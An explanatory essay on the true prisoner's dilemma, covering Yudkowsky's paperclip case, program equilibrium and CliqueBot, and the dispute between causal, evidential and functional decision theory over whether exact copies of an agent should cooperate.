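# The true prisoner's dilemma between agents that read each other's source code

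## The true prisoner's dilemma and the game of submitting programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) reports 62,000 Google Scholar results for the game's name.

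In a *true* prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs already account for everything the players care about, including sympathy and moral scruples, so each player prefers to defect even when the other cooperates. Agents that run on code can show each other their code, so that neither has to guess what the other will do. Since the 1980s, game theorists and computer scientists have studied how such agents play the one-shot dilemma and whether it is still a dilemma for them.

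### The base game

The table below shows the game with the payoffs used throughout. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits these numbers exactly. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to give their cap away. If they swap, each gets 2. If both keep their caps, each gets 1. If only one gives a cap away, that person gets 0 and the other, who now has both caps, gets 3.

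If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 2 by handing over his and 3 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets 0 by handing over his and 1 by keeping it. Defecting earns him one more point in either case, so it *strictly dominates* cooperating, which means it is better whatever the other player does. The same is true for Rose, so mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*, the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone. Yet both players prefer the swap. Mutual cooperation *Pareto-dominates* mutual defection, meaning that it leaves nobody worse off and at least one player, here both, better off.

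The argument does not require Bill to predict Rose's move or to know how she values caps. It also does not require anyone to compare a point for Bill with a point for Rose.

Randomizing does not help either. If a player cooperates with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, the player's expected payoff is

1 + 2*q* − *p*.

A player's own cooperation (*p*) lowers their score by up to one point, and the other player's cooperation (*q*) raises it by up to two. The case for defecting rests entirely on avoiding that loss, and it holds as long as changing *p* doesn't change *q*. Most proposals for producing cooperation in a one-shot game either make *q* depend on something the player does or change the payoffs.

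All this depends on the game being played only once. Flood and Dresher thought their game was a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games, since their two subjects did not defect in every one of the hundred rounds. In comments on a draft, John Nash pointed out that a hundred rounds with the same partner are a different game, and that the subjects' play did not show that defecting is irrational in a single round. In repeated play, a player can punish a defection in a later round, which is impossible when there is only one.

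### Yudkowsky's paperclip case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, argued in his 2008 essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that the usual picture of the game is "fake". In his version of the prison story, both prisoners face one year in jail. Testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two years to the other's. A prisoner therefore serves no time if only he testifies, one year if both stay silent, two if both testify, and three if only the other testifies. Subtracting each sentence from three gives the payoffs of the base game.

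But the payoffs are years in jail, and a prisoner may care about more than their own sentence. Readers are therefore told to imagine that the prisoners are entirely selfish. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot do this, just as jurors cannot forget how events turned out when instructed to. Most readers do not wholly prefer going free while a confederate serves three years. They look for ways to reach mutual silence because it seems to them the good outcome. Anyone who feels that way ranks mutual silence above going free alone, which reverses the top two outcomes in the matrix, and the remaining question is whether the other player feels the same.

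*Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2017) comes close to a direct test of his claim about people. In the experiment, 96 students in Zürich played a dilemma for money in which one player moves first and the other replies. Every subject stated in advance how they would reply to cooperation and to defection. Someone replying to cooperation doesn't have to guess what the other player will do, and chooses between a larger sum for themselves and an outcome in which both do fairly well. Forty-five of the 96 subjects (47%) chose to cooperate in reply to cooperation, but only 16% would cooperate with someone who had defected. A model in which people maximize only their own expected money fitted about 28% of the observations.

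For about half of these students, then, the money payoffs did not match their preferences. The other half took the money, and for them the game may have been close to a real dilemma, at least at stakes of a few Swiss francs. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) varied the amounts across eight such games, played online. Few people returned cooperation in all eight. Most returned it in some games but not others, and did so more often when defecting gained them less and cost the first mover more. All eight games were dilemmas in money, but how many were also dilemmas in the players' own preferences seems to have depended on the amounts and the person.

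Yudkowsky therefore replaces the confederate with an agent nobody sympathizes with, a hypothetical "paperclip maximizer" whose only goal is that there be more paperclips. In his scenario, four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humanity can produce the substance only by working with the maximizer, which comes from another dimension and would use the substance to make paperclips. Each side then gets one chance to seize an extra share, but seizing destroys some of the substance.

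| | Paperclip maximizer: C | Paperclip maximizer: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity: C** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity: D** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

With lives counted in billions, the payoffs match those of the base game. (The essay's abstract matrix uses 5, 3, 2 and 0, which puts the outcomes in the same order.) Whatever the maximizer does, humanity saves a billion more people by defecting, and the maximizer gets two fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky chose the figures to provoke indignation at trading lives for paperclips. He adds that the maximizer feels no pleasure, pain or sense of betrayal, so there is no one on the other side to pity. Three billion lives and no paperclips does seem better here than two billion lives and two paperclips. The maximizer ranks these two outcomes the other way just as firmly, but both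 sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The example removes sympathy as a reason to cooperate more thoroughly than it removes moral objections to defecting. Someone might think it wrong to break faith even with a machine that cannot mind, and so rank the outcomes differently. Yudkowsky excludes this by asking readers to compare the resulting worlds, judging each "leaving aside the actions that produced it". That is a reasonable way to build an example, but it means that someone who considers defecting seriously wrong in itself is not in a true prisoner's dilemma, even against a paperclip maximizer.

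The scenario also rules out the usual ways of escaping the dilemma. Humanity and the maximizer have never dealt with each other before and never will again, so neither can judge the other by its past behavior or retaliate later. The maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humanity cannot reward it by making paperclips in ours or threaten to destroy any here. The chance to seize comes just before the passage between the dimensions collapses. Each of these escapes would add rounds to the game or change the payoffs, so the players would no longer be in the one-shot game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.

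### What the numbers already include

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that none of this should be necessary, because the entries in a payoff matrix are supposed to sum up everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player's outcome. He said that nearly every game theory text and lecture he knew got this right, but students kept misunderstanding it however often their teachers repeated it. Yudkowsky replied that this was his point. The prison story presents the entries as if they were money or years, when they should be "utilons", units of utility. Telling students this does little good until they have an example in which the visible quantities really are the utilities. Hanson granted that the paperclips made the point clearer, but he would still begin an introductory course with the prisoners, because beginners need a simple, vivid example before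 an exact one.

The two men disagree about teaching. About the game they agree, and their agreement fixes what "true" means: a true prisoner's dilemma is the textbook game with the definition taken at its word. It follows that nobody can explain cooperation in such a game by the players' kindness, since whatever kindness they have is already in the numbers. (Some go further and hold that a player who cooperates thereby shows the numbers to have been wrong, an argument that matters most when the players are copies of one another.)

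Yudkowsky did not offer the case as an argument for defecting. When a reader took him that way, he answered, "I didn't say I would defect." In a postscript in the book edition of *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he says he thinks two agents can sometimes rationally reach mutual cooperation, where the other player will cooperate if it expects the same in return. But before discussing this, he requires readers to give up the feeling that mutual cooperation is nice in itself. A reader who sees that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, but not that defecting against a cooperator beats mutual cooperation, has not yet understood the problem.

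The essay, though, gives humanity no way to look inside the paperclip maximizer and gives neither side a way to commit itself to a move. Readers immediately raised both issues in the comments. One asked how the two might "credibly bind ourselves to cooperation"; another thought the clause about past and future dealings was meant to rule this out. A third suggested putting a bomb on each side's pile of the substance and giving the other side the remote control. That might well work, but only because a defector would lose its own share and so would no longer get the payoff of 3.

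Another reader kept the numbers the same and suggested that two perfectly rational players with different goals would cooperate if each could verify this about the other, because each would work out that it will defect if and only if the other does. But what a rational player does in this game is in dispute, so knowing that the other is rational would not tell either player which move to expect. Seeing the procedure the other uses to choose its move might tell them. Another commenter came close to this idea by proposing to treat each player as a policy that takes the other's policy as input, and to look for pairs of policies that are stable together.

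### The program game

By 2008 computer scientists already had a precise version of that idea. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave it its standard form. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Daniel Filan that the idea was first proposed in about 1984 and that later authors reinvented it several times.

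Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's remark that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two people must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would most like the other's space to be open and their own closed, but both prefer two open disks to two closed ones. In the *program game*, each person submits a program that makes the decision for them.

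1. Each designer writes a program in an agreed language and submits it, without having seen the other designer's program.
2. A computer runs each program and gives it the source code of the other as input.
3. Each program stops and outputs C or D.
4. The two designers receive the payoffs that the base game assigns to that pair of moves.

If the designers submit programs *A* and *B*, the moves are *A*(*B*) and *B*(*A*), and each designer receives their payoff in the base game for that pair of moves. A designer may be a person, a company or another agent, as long as the payoffs measure the designer's utility.

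The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always outputs C and DefectBot always outputs D. If designers could submit only these two, the program game would be the base game with an extra step. Oesterheld points out that a longer program, such as one that loops ten times and then cooperates, likewise offers nothing more than one that just cooperates. The second step changes the game, because the programs receive each other's code while they run. A program can then cooperate on any condition that it can check in the other's text. For example, the rules allow a program that cooperates whenever the fifth character of the other's code is an "a", though Oesterheld adds that there is no reason to submit it.

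A program game cannot allow every program. Suppose one designer's instruction is "do the same as the other" and the other's is "do the opposite". No pair of moves satisfies both, and programs that carried out these instructions by running each other would never stop. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by using a language without loops, so that every program halts, and by giving a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) directly requires every permitted program to halt with a move against every other. It also requires that the constant programs be permitted, so that the larger game contains the base game.

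A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs where neither designer would gain by changing only their own. Two DefectBots form one, because a DefectBot earns 1 against DefectBot and no other program can earn more. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that for every equilibrium of a base game in unrandomized moves, the constant programs that make those moves form a program equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma can also have other program equilibria. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, now usually called CliqueBot, forms an equilibrium with its copy in which both designers get 2.

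In the formula above, *q*, the other program's probability of cooperating, now depends on the code the designer submits. A designer who changes that code to avoid losing one point by cooperating may lose the two points gained when the other program cooperates.

Oesterheld thinks the program game is a fairly literal model of some interactions between parties that deploy AI systems. For example, a charity could publish the code of the system that decides its donations, and another charity's system could read that code before deciding its own. He contrasts this with the stock market, where trading programs already play against one another but their owners keep the code secret, because one trader's gain is mostly another's loss and revealing the code brings no benefit. Owners have a motive to reveal their code when doing so can secure a joint gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

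### Commitment

In the base game, both players still defect even if one moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. The second player now has conditional strategies, such as imitating the first. If the first player could count on imitation, they would cooperate, because cooperating would bring 2 and defecting 1. But once the first player has cooperated, the second gets 3 by defecting and 2 by imitating. The first player foresees this and defects, and so does the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the farmer's dilemma, after David Hume's story of two neighbours who each lose a harvest because neither trusts the other to return a day's help.

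The farmers lack *commitment*. A player commits by fixing in advance, visibly and irrevocably, how they will act, possibly depending on what the other player does. Their preferences stay the same. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a player can benefit from limiting their own options like this. In the program game, submitting a program is a commitment, because the program that the other side reads is the one that runs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) notes that this is why inspecting code allows commitments that ordinary matrix-form games do not.

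The definition needs both "visibly" and "irrevocably". If the programs cannot see each other's source code, choosing a program amounts to choosing a move, as in the base game. The game also reduces to the base game if a designer can swap programs after the inspection. The other program reads a cooperative program's source code and outputs C, but the designer runs DefectBot instead and gets a payoff of 3. An opposing designer who expected the swap would have no reason to submit a program that cooperates. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes made after inspection and code that the other side cannot fully inspect among the practical weaknesses of this approach.

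Philosophers met the same difficulty before the discussion involved programs. David Gauthier considered "transparent" people, whose intentions are completely visible to others. If a player intends to reciprocate, the other can see this and respond to it. But the other still needs a reason to expect the player to carry out that intention when there is something to gain by dropping it. Peter Danielson changed the question from how to play the game to how to design agents that would play it well. He treated a conditional strategy as an algorithm that makes an agent the kind of player it is, rather than as an intention that Gauthier's people might abandon when the time came, so the way the agent is built has to make the strategy irrevocable.

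Some devices of this sort already exist. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out its terms automatically. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) analyses one-shot games in which players use such contracts to commit to a response to each action the other might take, and finds that efficient cooperation can then be an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. An ordinary legal contract with a fine for defecting could also bring about cooperation, but it would do so by changing the payoffs. The fine lowers the payoff of 3 for defecting, and if it is large enough, the parties are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that altered itself to care about the other player would also change the payoffs.

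### Utility, rule and move

Three things are easy to confuse here because in ordinary life they belong to one person: the designer's utility function, the program's rule and the move. The utility function gives the outcomes the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. The rule determines how the program chooses, such as "cooperate if the other code is identical to mine". The move is the C or D the program outputs. CliqueBot has a rule but no payoffs of its own. Filan remarks that the earliest programs in this literature make one comparison that their author wrote in, and compute no expected utility.

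If two designers both submit CliqueBot, both programs output C and each designer gets 2 points. Each designer would still prefer the 3 points from defecting while the other program cooperates. So the outputs are no evidence that the designers care about each other or have stopped wanting to exploit a cooperator. Neither can get the extra point, because a designer chooses only the program, and CliqueBot would have responded differently to a different program.

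The base payoffs can be a true prisoner's dilemma even if the game of submitting programs is not. They are one if each designer, after counting everything they care about, still ranks the four outcomes in the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma.

The program game needs a separate test because its options are programs, and there may be a great many of them. With only two moves, defection is dominant exactly when mutual defection is the only equilibrium. With more options, mutual defection can be the only equilibrium even if defection is not dominant, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "dominance PD" from an "equilibrium PD". The farmer's dilemma is an equilibrium PD. Its only equilibrium has both players defecting, but the first player has no dominant move, since cooperating is better against an imitator and defecting is better against someone who always defects.

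DefectBot is not dominant in the program game if designers may submit CliqueBot, because DefectBot earns 1 against CliqueBot, while a second CliqueBot earns 2. For any given kind of agent, we still need to find out whether the designers prefer to defect on a cooperator and, as a harder question, whether mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome of their choice of programs.

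## Two copies of one agent: is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

Suppose the two players are copies of one agent, a deterministic program that runs in two separate rooms with the same inputs. Each copy knows that the other is a copy. They exchange no code, make no commitment and play the base game once. Their moves must match, so each copy will get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. But nothing that happens in one room affects the other, and a copy gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whichever move the other makes. People who agree on these facts still disagree about what a copy should do and whether the game is still a true prisoner's dilemma.

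Two copies of an agent face a prisoner's dilemma only if each wants something for itself, as Bill and Rose each want caps for themselves. Two copies of the paperclip maximizer would count the same paperclips, so every outcome would be worth the same to both, and none could give one copy 3 points and the other 0. We therefore assume that each copy cares only about its own points.

### Superrationality

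Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, argued that players can cooperate in a one-shot dilemma because both are rational. According to the LessWrong topic page *prisoners dilemma*, he observed that if a problem has only one rational answer, whatever it is, two rational players should both realize this. They can therefore rule out the two outcomes in which their moves differ. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players do better under mutual cooperation, so the rational answer must be to cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*.

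One critic objects to the order of the steps. If we start with the payoffs, defecting strictly dominates, so both players defect and their moves still match. Mutual defection is as symmetrical as mutual cooperation, so symmetry alone doesn't determine which one occurs. A defender of Hofstadter can reply that the dominance argument compares 3 with 2 and 1 with 0, and that each comparison includes an outcome that will not occur if the moves match.

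The argument therefore works only if the players know that their moves will match, and their rationality does not guarantee that. Rational agents can have different goals and use different decision procedures. Someone could copy a superrational agent's program and add one line that makes it defect against the original. If the original took the altered program for another superrational agent, it would cooperate and get 0. The altered program would behave like the original in every other case, so it is hard to say what makes it less rational.

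Exact copies avoid this problem because their moves match by construction, whatever "rational" means. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a broader form of superrationality that requires only a sufficiently similar opponent, since cooperating then makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. He applies this to civilizations elsewhere in a large universe or multiverse, arguing that if we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they do the same for us.

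### The causal reply

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action whose effects are best in expectation. *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, on the blog Technically Exists, works through a game between "psychological twins" with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and finds that the theory still recommends defecting. Both twins' moves follow from the same way of thinking in the same situation, but neither move causes the other. Each twin should therefore treat the other's move as fixed, though unknown, and defecting gives a higher payoff whichever move that is.

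A causal reasoner knows that both copies will accept the argument for defecting and get 1 each, and it can agree that a pair of cooperators would do better. It might even wish to cooperate with its copy while knowing that this will never happen. But it can choose only its own move, C or D, and not which pair of copies it belongs to.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a rival theory, *functional decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs. The program runs in both rooms, so if it output C, both copies would get 2. A copy that follows this theory therefore cooperates.

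In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls both this recommendation and the theory's advice about blackmail "insane". In his example, someone can escape ruin by making a single payment of one dollar to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because a blackmailer would probably have left alone the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz answers that the victim has already been blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be a target. One can similarly object that each copy would welcome the other's cooperation but cannot choose it.

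Soares has a different view of who is choosing. In *notes on can you control the past*, he writes that an agent can exist at several places and times, and that it controls what comes after each of them. This is closer to true of the agent's decision algorithm, which is much smaller than the whole person and exists in more places. On this view, a copy doesn't have to affect the other room from its own, because the algorithm that makes the choice is already running in both. A causal theorist can accept this and still ask what this run of the algorithm brings about, because each copy wants points for itself and not for every run.

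### Soares and his critic

Soares had defended cooperation between such agents earlier, in the comments on the original posting of *Dark Arts of Rationality*, now on his site Minding Our Way. The post is mostly about ways to motivate oneself, including by cultivating false beliefs. Soares has since disclaimed it, saying that people can get the same benefits without fooling themselves. The post uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that the best strategy depends on the opponents. If every other player is a TrollBot, a program that cooperates only with players who cooperate with DefectBot, a player does better by cooperating with DefectBot.

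A reader objected that this was a different game, because the only strategies in a true prisoner's dilemma are CooperateBot and DefectBot. Soares answered that the dilemma doesn't require players to be ignorant of what their opponent is like. Someone who uses timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, should cooperate if they expect their opponent to use it too.

A critic replied that such players are no longer in a true prisoner's dilemma, and gave two separate arguments. The first is that the payoffs imply that both players prefer D to C, so a player who chooses C shows that the payoffs did not represent its real preferences. The second leaves the payoffs unchanged but restricts the possible outcomes. If the moves must match, (C, D) and (D, C) are unreachable, so the only choice is between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and both players really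 do prefer to cooperate.

Soares replied that he could prefer to defect and still cooperate, because he had reason to believe his opponent would make the same move. The reason would be a logical relation between the two moves, such as both players using the same decision theory, rather than a causal influence.

### Does cooperating prove the payoffs wrong?

Whether two copies of one agent face a prisoner's dilemma depends on what payoffs are. The economist Ken Binmore treats them as a record of choices. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes his procedure for filling in the payoff table. Binmore asks what a player would do if they knew the other player had cooperated. If the answer is "defect", he writes a larger number for defecting on a cooperator than for mutual cooperation. He then asks the same question about an opponent who has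 defected. On this view, explaining the player's choice by the larger payoff is "nonsense", since the payoff is larger only because the player would make that choice. A consistent player who would defect in both cases will also defect without knowing the other's move.

On this *revealed-preference* reading, cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma is impossible by definition. If two copies cooperate, they must have been playing some other game, and the theorist would have to write down a different payoff table. Soares's critic is then right that the game isn't a true prisoner's dilemma, but this gives the copies no reason to defect, since they would still get 2 each by cooperating.

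Lehtinen thinks that rational players defect, but he rejects Binmore's reason. He argues that choices in a game cannot define its payoffs, because the players cannot choose among all the outcomes. He uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. If he proposes, she may accept, which is worth 3 to him, or refuse, which is worth 1. Darcy's choice cannot reveal which of these he prefers, because Elizabeth decides between them. A player in the base game likewise picks C or D but not the other player's move, so the choice does not show how the player ranks the four outcomes.

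Binmore's questions provide information about the ranking, but they concern a different situation, in which the player already knows the other's move. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can stand for what players would choose in imagined cases like these, but he denies that this settles by definition what they choose in the actual game.

If someone told one copy that the other had cooperated, it might well defect and take the 3 points. The moves would no longer have to match, because this copy would have an input that the other lacked. By Binmore's own test, its preferences are those of a true prisoner's dilemma. Yet without that information, the same copy might cooperate, because it expects the other to make the same move. So Soares's position is at least consistent, because an agent can prefer to defect against a cooperator and still cooperate with its copy.

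Lehtinen bases the case for defecting on dominance. In his calculation, as in the base game, defecting is better by one point whatever the probability *p* that the other player cooperates. Cooperating in a real prisoner's dilemma is conceptually possible, but Lehtinen would call a player who did so irrational.

His calculation uses the same *p* for both moves. That is correct if the two players' moves are independent, or if only the effects of a player's move matter. But if a copy treats its own move as evidence about the other's, *p* is 1 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects, so cooperating gives the higher payoff. His argument works against Binmore, but he assumes that a copy should not treat its move as evidence in this way, which is the point people disagree about.

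Schwarz's *Iterated prisoner dilemmas* distinguishes two meanings of "utility". In the revealed-preference tradition, an agent's dispositions to choose determine its utilities, so a game in which someone would cooperate other than by mistake is not a true prisoner's dilemma for that person. Philosophers more often use "utility" for how much an agent desires an outcome. What people desire and what they choose can then differ, and the connection between them is normative, in that a rational agent *ought* to choose an act that strictly dominates the others.

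If utility measures desire, two copies can cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma, but Schwarz thinks they ought not to. He holds that a player in a true dilemma should defect whatever they believe about the other player, and he presents this as uncontroversial. But people who recommend cooperating with a copy dispute it. They deny that dominance justifies defecting when the other player's move varies with one's own.

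### Are two of the outcomes unreachable?

The argument from unreachable outcomes does not depend on what utility means. Soares's critic illustrated it with someone playing against their own reflection. That player can never reach (C, D) or (D, C), so the critic concluded that they should cooperate even if they reason in purely causal terms, and that the choice of decision theory makes no difference. The argument requires the set-up to exclude the unequal outcomes before the players choose. It does not apply to two game theorists who both defect, since their moves match only because each has worked out what to do.

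But the choice of decision theory does make a difference. A player's movement causes the reflection's movement, whereas one copy's move does not cause the other's. Causal decision theory therefore recommends cooperating with the reflection and defecting against the copy, even though the two cases exclude exactly the same outcomes.

The word "unreachable" is also a problem. A deterministic program with fixed inputs makes only one move. If that move is D, mutual cooperation is unreachable too, and the copy has nothing to choose because only (D, D) can occur. To have a choice between 2 and 1, a copy must suppose that the program could output either move and that both runs would output the same one. A causal reasoner instead supposes that this run's output could change while the other run's stays the same, which brings back (D, C) and its payoff of 3. Both suppositions depart from what actually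 happens, and a list of the outcomes that can occur does not settle which one an agent should use.

Even if the two outcomes are unreachable, the copies can still have preferences about them. A copy that cannot get 3, for example, may still prefer it to 2. Removing those outcomes from the table changes what the copies can get, but not how they rank all four outcomes.

The critic advised against calling a situation a true prisoner's dilemma if the unequal outcomes cannot occur in it, because someone might conclude that cooperation is rational in the ordinary one-shot game. That worry is reasonable, since the argument for cooperating with an exact copy does not apply to a stranger. But specifying who the players are can also prevent the mistake.

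### When the moves match only most of the time

Suppose now that the other player's move matches one's own with probability *r*, whichever move one makes. *Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the action that it would be best news to learn it had taken. An evidential reasoner who cooperates gets 2 if the moves match and 0 if they don't, so the expected payoff is 2*r*. One who defects gets 1 if they match and 3 if they don't:

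*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*.

Cooperating is better when 2*r* is greater than 3 − 2*r*, which means when *r* is above 3/4.

| Probability of a match (*r*) | Expected payoff of C | Expected payoff of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

When *r* is strictly between 0 and 1, all four outcomes are possible. At *r* = 0.99, a cooperator still has a one in a hundred chance of getting 0, and a defector has a one in a hundred chance of getting 3. The situation is a true prisoner's dilemma even by the critic's rule. The evidential reasoner cooperates in it because the moves are correlated, and the correlation does not have to be perfect.

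The threshold depends on the payoffs. *A Case for Cooperation* uses *T* for the temptation payoff from defecting on a cooperator, *R* for the reward for mutual cooperation, *Q* for the payoff when both defect (the "quarrel") and *S* for the sucker's payoff. In these letters, the evidential reasoner cooperates when

*r* > (*T* − *S*) / [(*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *Q*)].

The threshold is 5/6 for the payoffs in Yudkowsky's abstract matrix (5, 3, 2 and 0). It is above 1/2 in every prisoner's dilemma, because the gap between the best and worst payoffs is wider than the gap between the two middle ones.

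A high chance that the players' moves match is not enough to favor cooperation if it holds for only one of the moves. Suppose the other player cooperates 95% of the time whatever one does. A cooperator's move then matches the other player's 95% of the time, but the expected payoff is 1.9 for cooperating and 2.9 for defecting. With the base payoffs, an evidential reasoner cooperates only if the other player is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the reasoner cooperates than when the reasoner defects.

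A causal reasoner can accept all these probabilities and still reject the calculation, because *r* measures how much a player's move reveals about the other's move, not how much it affects that move. In the formula for the base game, 1 + 2*q* − *p*, *q* is the other player's probability of cooperating. The evidential reasoner sets *q* to *r* when considering cooperation and to 1 − *r* when considering defection. The causal reasoner uses the same *q* for both, so cooperating always scores one point less than defecting, even when *r* is 1.

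Technically Exists describes XOR blackmail, an example in which choosing by what would be good news looks like a mistake. A homeowner hears a rumor that the house has termites, which would cost $1 million to deal with. An accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are termites and the owner will not pay, or there are no termites and the owner will pay. The letter explains all this. An evidential reasoner will pay, because paying would be a sign that the house has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and both causal and functional decision theory recommend refusing.

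Functional decision theory agrees with the evidential view about exact copies because it treats the two moves as outputs of one procedure. When the match is imperfect, its advice depends on why the moves tend to match. It counts the other player usually running the same procedure as a reason to cooperate, but not a merely statistical association. It may be hard to tell which kind of connection exists. Technically Exists points out that functional decision theory had no fully general method for modeling logical dependencies, whereas causal decision theory has a known method for building its causal models.

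### What the definitions leave open

Some of this dispute is only about what to call the game. If payoffs record what players choose, copies that cooperate are not in a true prisoner's dilemma. If all four outcomes must be possible, exact copies are not in one, but copies that match 99% of the time can be. If each player only has to rank the outcomes in the right order, counting everything it cares about, both kinds of copies can be in one. The last definition fits *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* best, since Yudkowsky built his example by changing what the two sides value. It also lets us keep the payoffs the same and ask how different kinds of players would act.

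Whether a copy should cooperate depends on whether an agent comparing its own moves should hold its copy's move fixed or let it vary with its own. None of the definitions settles this, and the payoffs don't either, because both sides accept them. Cooperating copies get 2 each and defecting copies get 1 each, but a causal theorist will answer that a defecting copy would have got 0, not 2, by changing only its own move.

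Agents that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate without resolving this disagreement. In the program game, a designer's program causally affects the other side's move, because the other program reads it before choosing. So even a designer who would defect against an exact copy can have a causal reason to submit a program that cooperates.

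## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

CliqueBot is the simplest program that gives the other designer such a reason. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against every other program. R. P. McAfee described a program of this kind in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard (1988) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and mentioned McAfee's in a note added just before printing. Tennenholtz arrived at the program again in 2004, in the paper that defined program equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, after the "clique" of identical programs.

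### Howard's tournament

Howard wanted a clear model of the argument from superrationality, which Anatol Rapoport had made in 1966, well before Hofstadter. Howard replaced the people with programs to avoid questions of free will and backwards causation, and imagined a tournament between the programs with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The players in this tournament cannot recognize each other as individuals. But each receives its opponent's program as data, so it can recognize the opponent's *type*, and two players are of the same type if they have the same program. Stored data count as part of the program, so a player that kept a record of earlier games would change its own type. Howard credits the idea of recognizing types to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. (A Gödel number encodes a whole text, such as a program,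 as a single number.)

Howard shows that CliqueBot, under the earlier name MIRROR, can do better than DefectBot. A designer might first think of simulating the opponent and then choosing the best reply. If both programs do this, neither ever finishes, so the rules need a time limit. The simulation also seems pointless, because defecting is better whatever the opponent does. By this reasoning, the designer might as well submit DefectBot.

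Suppose five DefectBots and five CliqueBots enter a tournament, and every player meets each of the other nine once. A DefectBot earns 1 point in every game, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot earns 1 point against each of the five DefectBots and 2 against each of the other four CliqueBots, for a total of 13. In general, a CliqueBot finishes one point ahead of the DefectBots for every other CliqueBot in the tournament, so a lone CliqueBot ties with them and two pull ahead. If a small group running other programs enters a population of CliqueBots, the newcomers do badly, because they earn at most 1 point in most of their games while the CliqueBots earn 2 in most of theirs.

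### How a program can refer to its own code

It is not obvious that CliqueBot can exist. It seems to need a copy of its own source code to compare with the other program's, but a program that contained all of its own source code plus further instructions would be longer than itself.

Howard solves this with a standard method from mathematical logic. The program has two parts: some instructions, followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions describe how to test another program:

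1. Check that its first part matches the quoted text.
2. Check that the rest of it is the quoted text again, this time in quotation marks.

The program consists of instructions and a quotation of those instructions. It uses the quotation twice, first to check the other program's instructions and then to check the other program's quotation, so it needs only one. Any program that passes both checks is identical to it.

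The paper's appendix contains a 37-line BASIC program that does this. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat them as stored data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through its stored lines twice. On the first pass it compares them with the other program's instructions, and on the second it puts DATA in front of each line and compares the result with the other program's data. It then prints "Same Program" or "Different Program". Replacing those messages with C and D turns the program into CliqueBot.

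McAfee worked in recursion theory, the mathematical study of computation. Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, a result in that field, shows how programs can refer to themselves. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. The diagonal lemma provides the same kind of self-reference for formulas of arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues informally call both techniques "quining".

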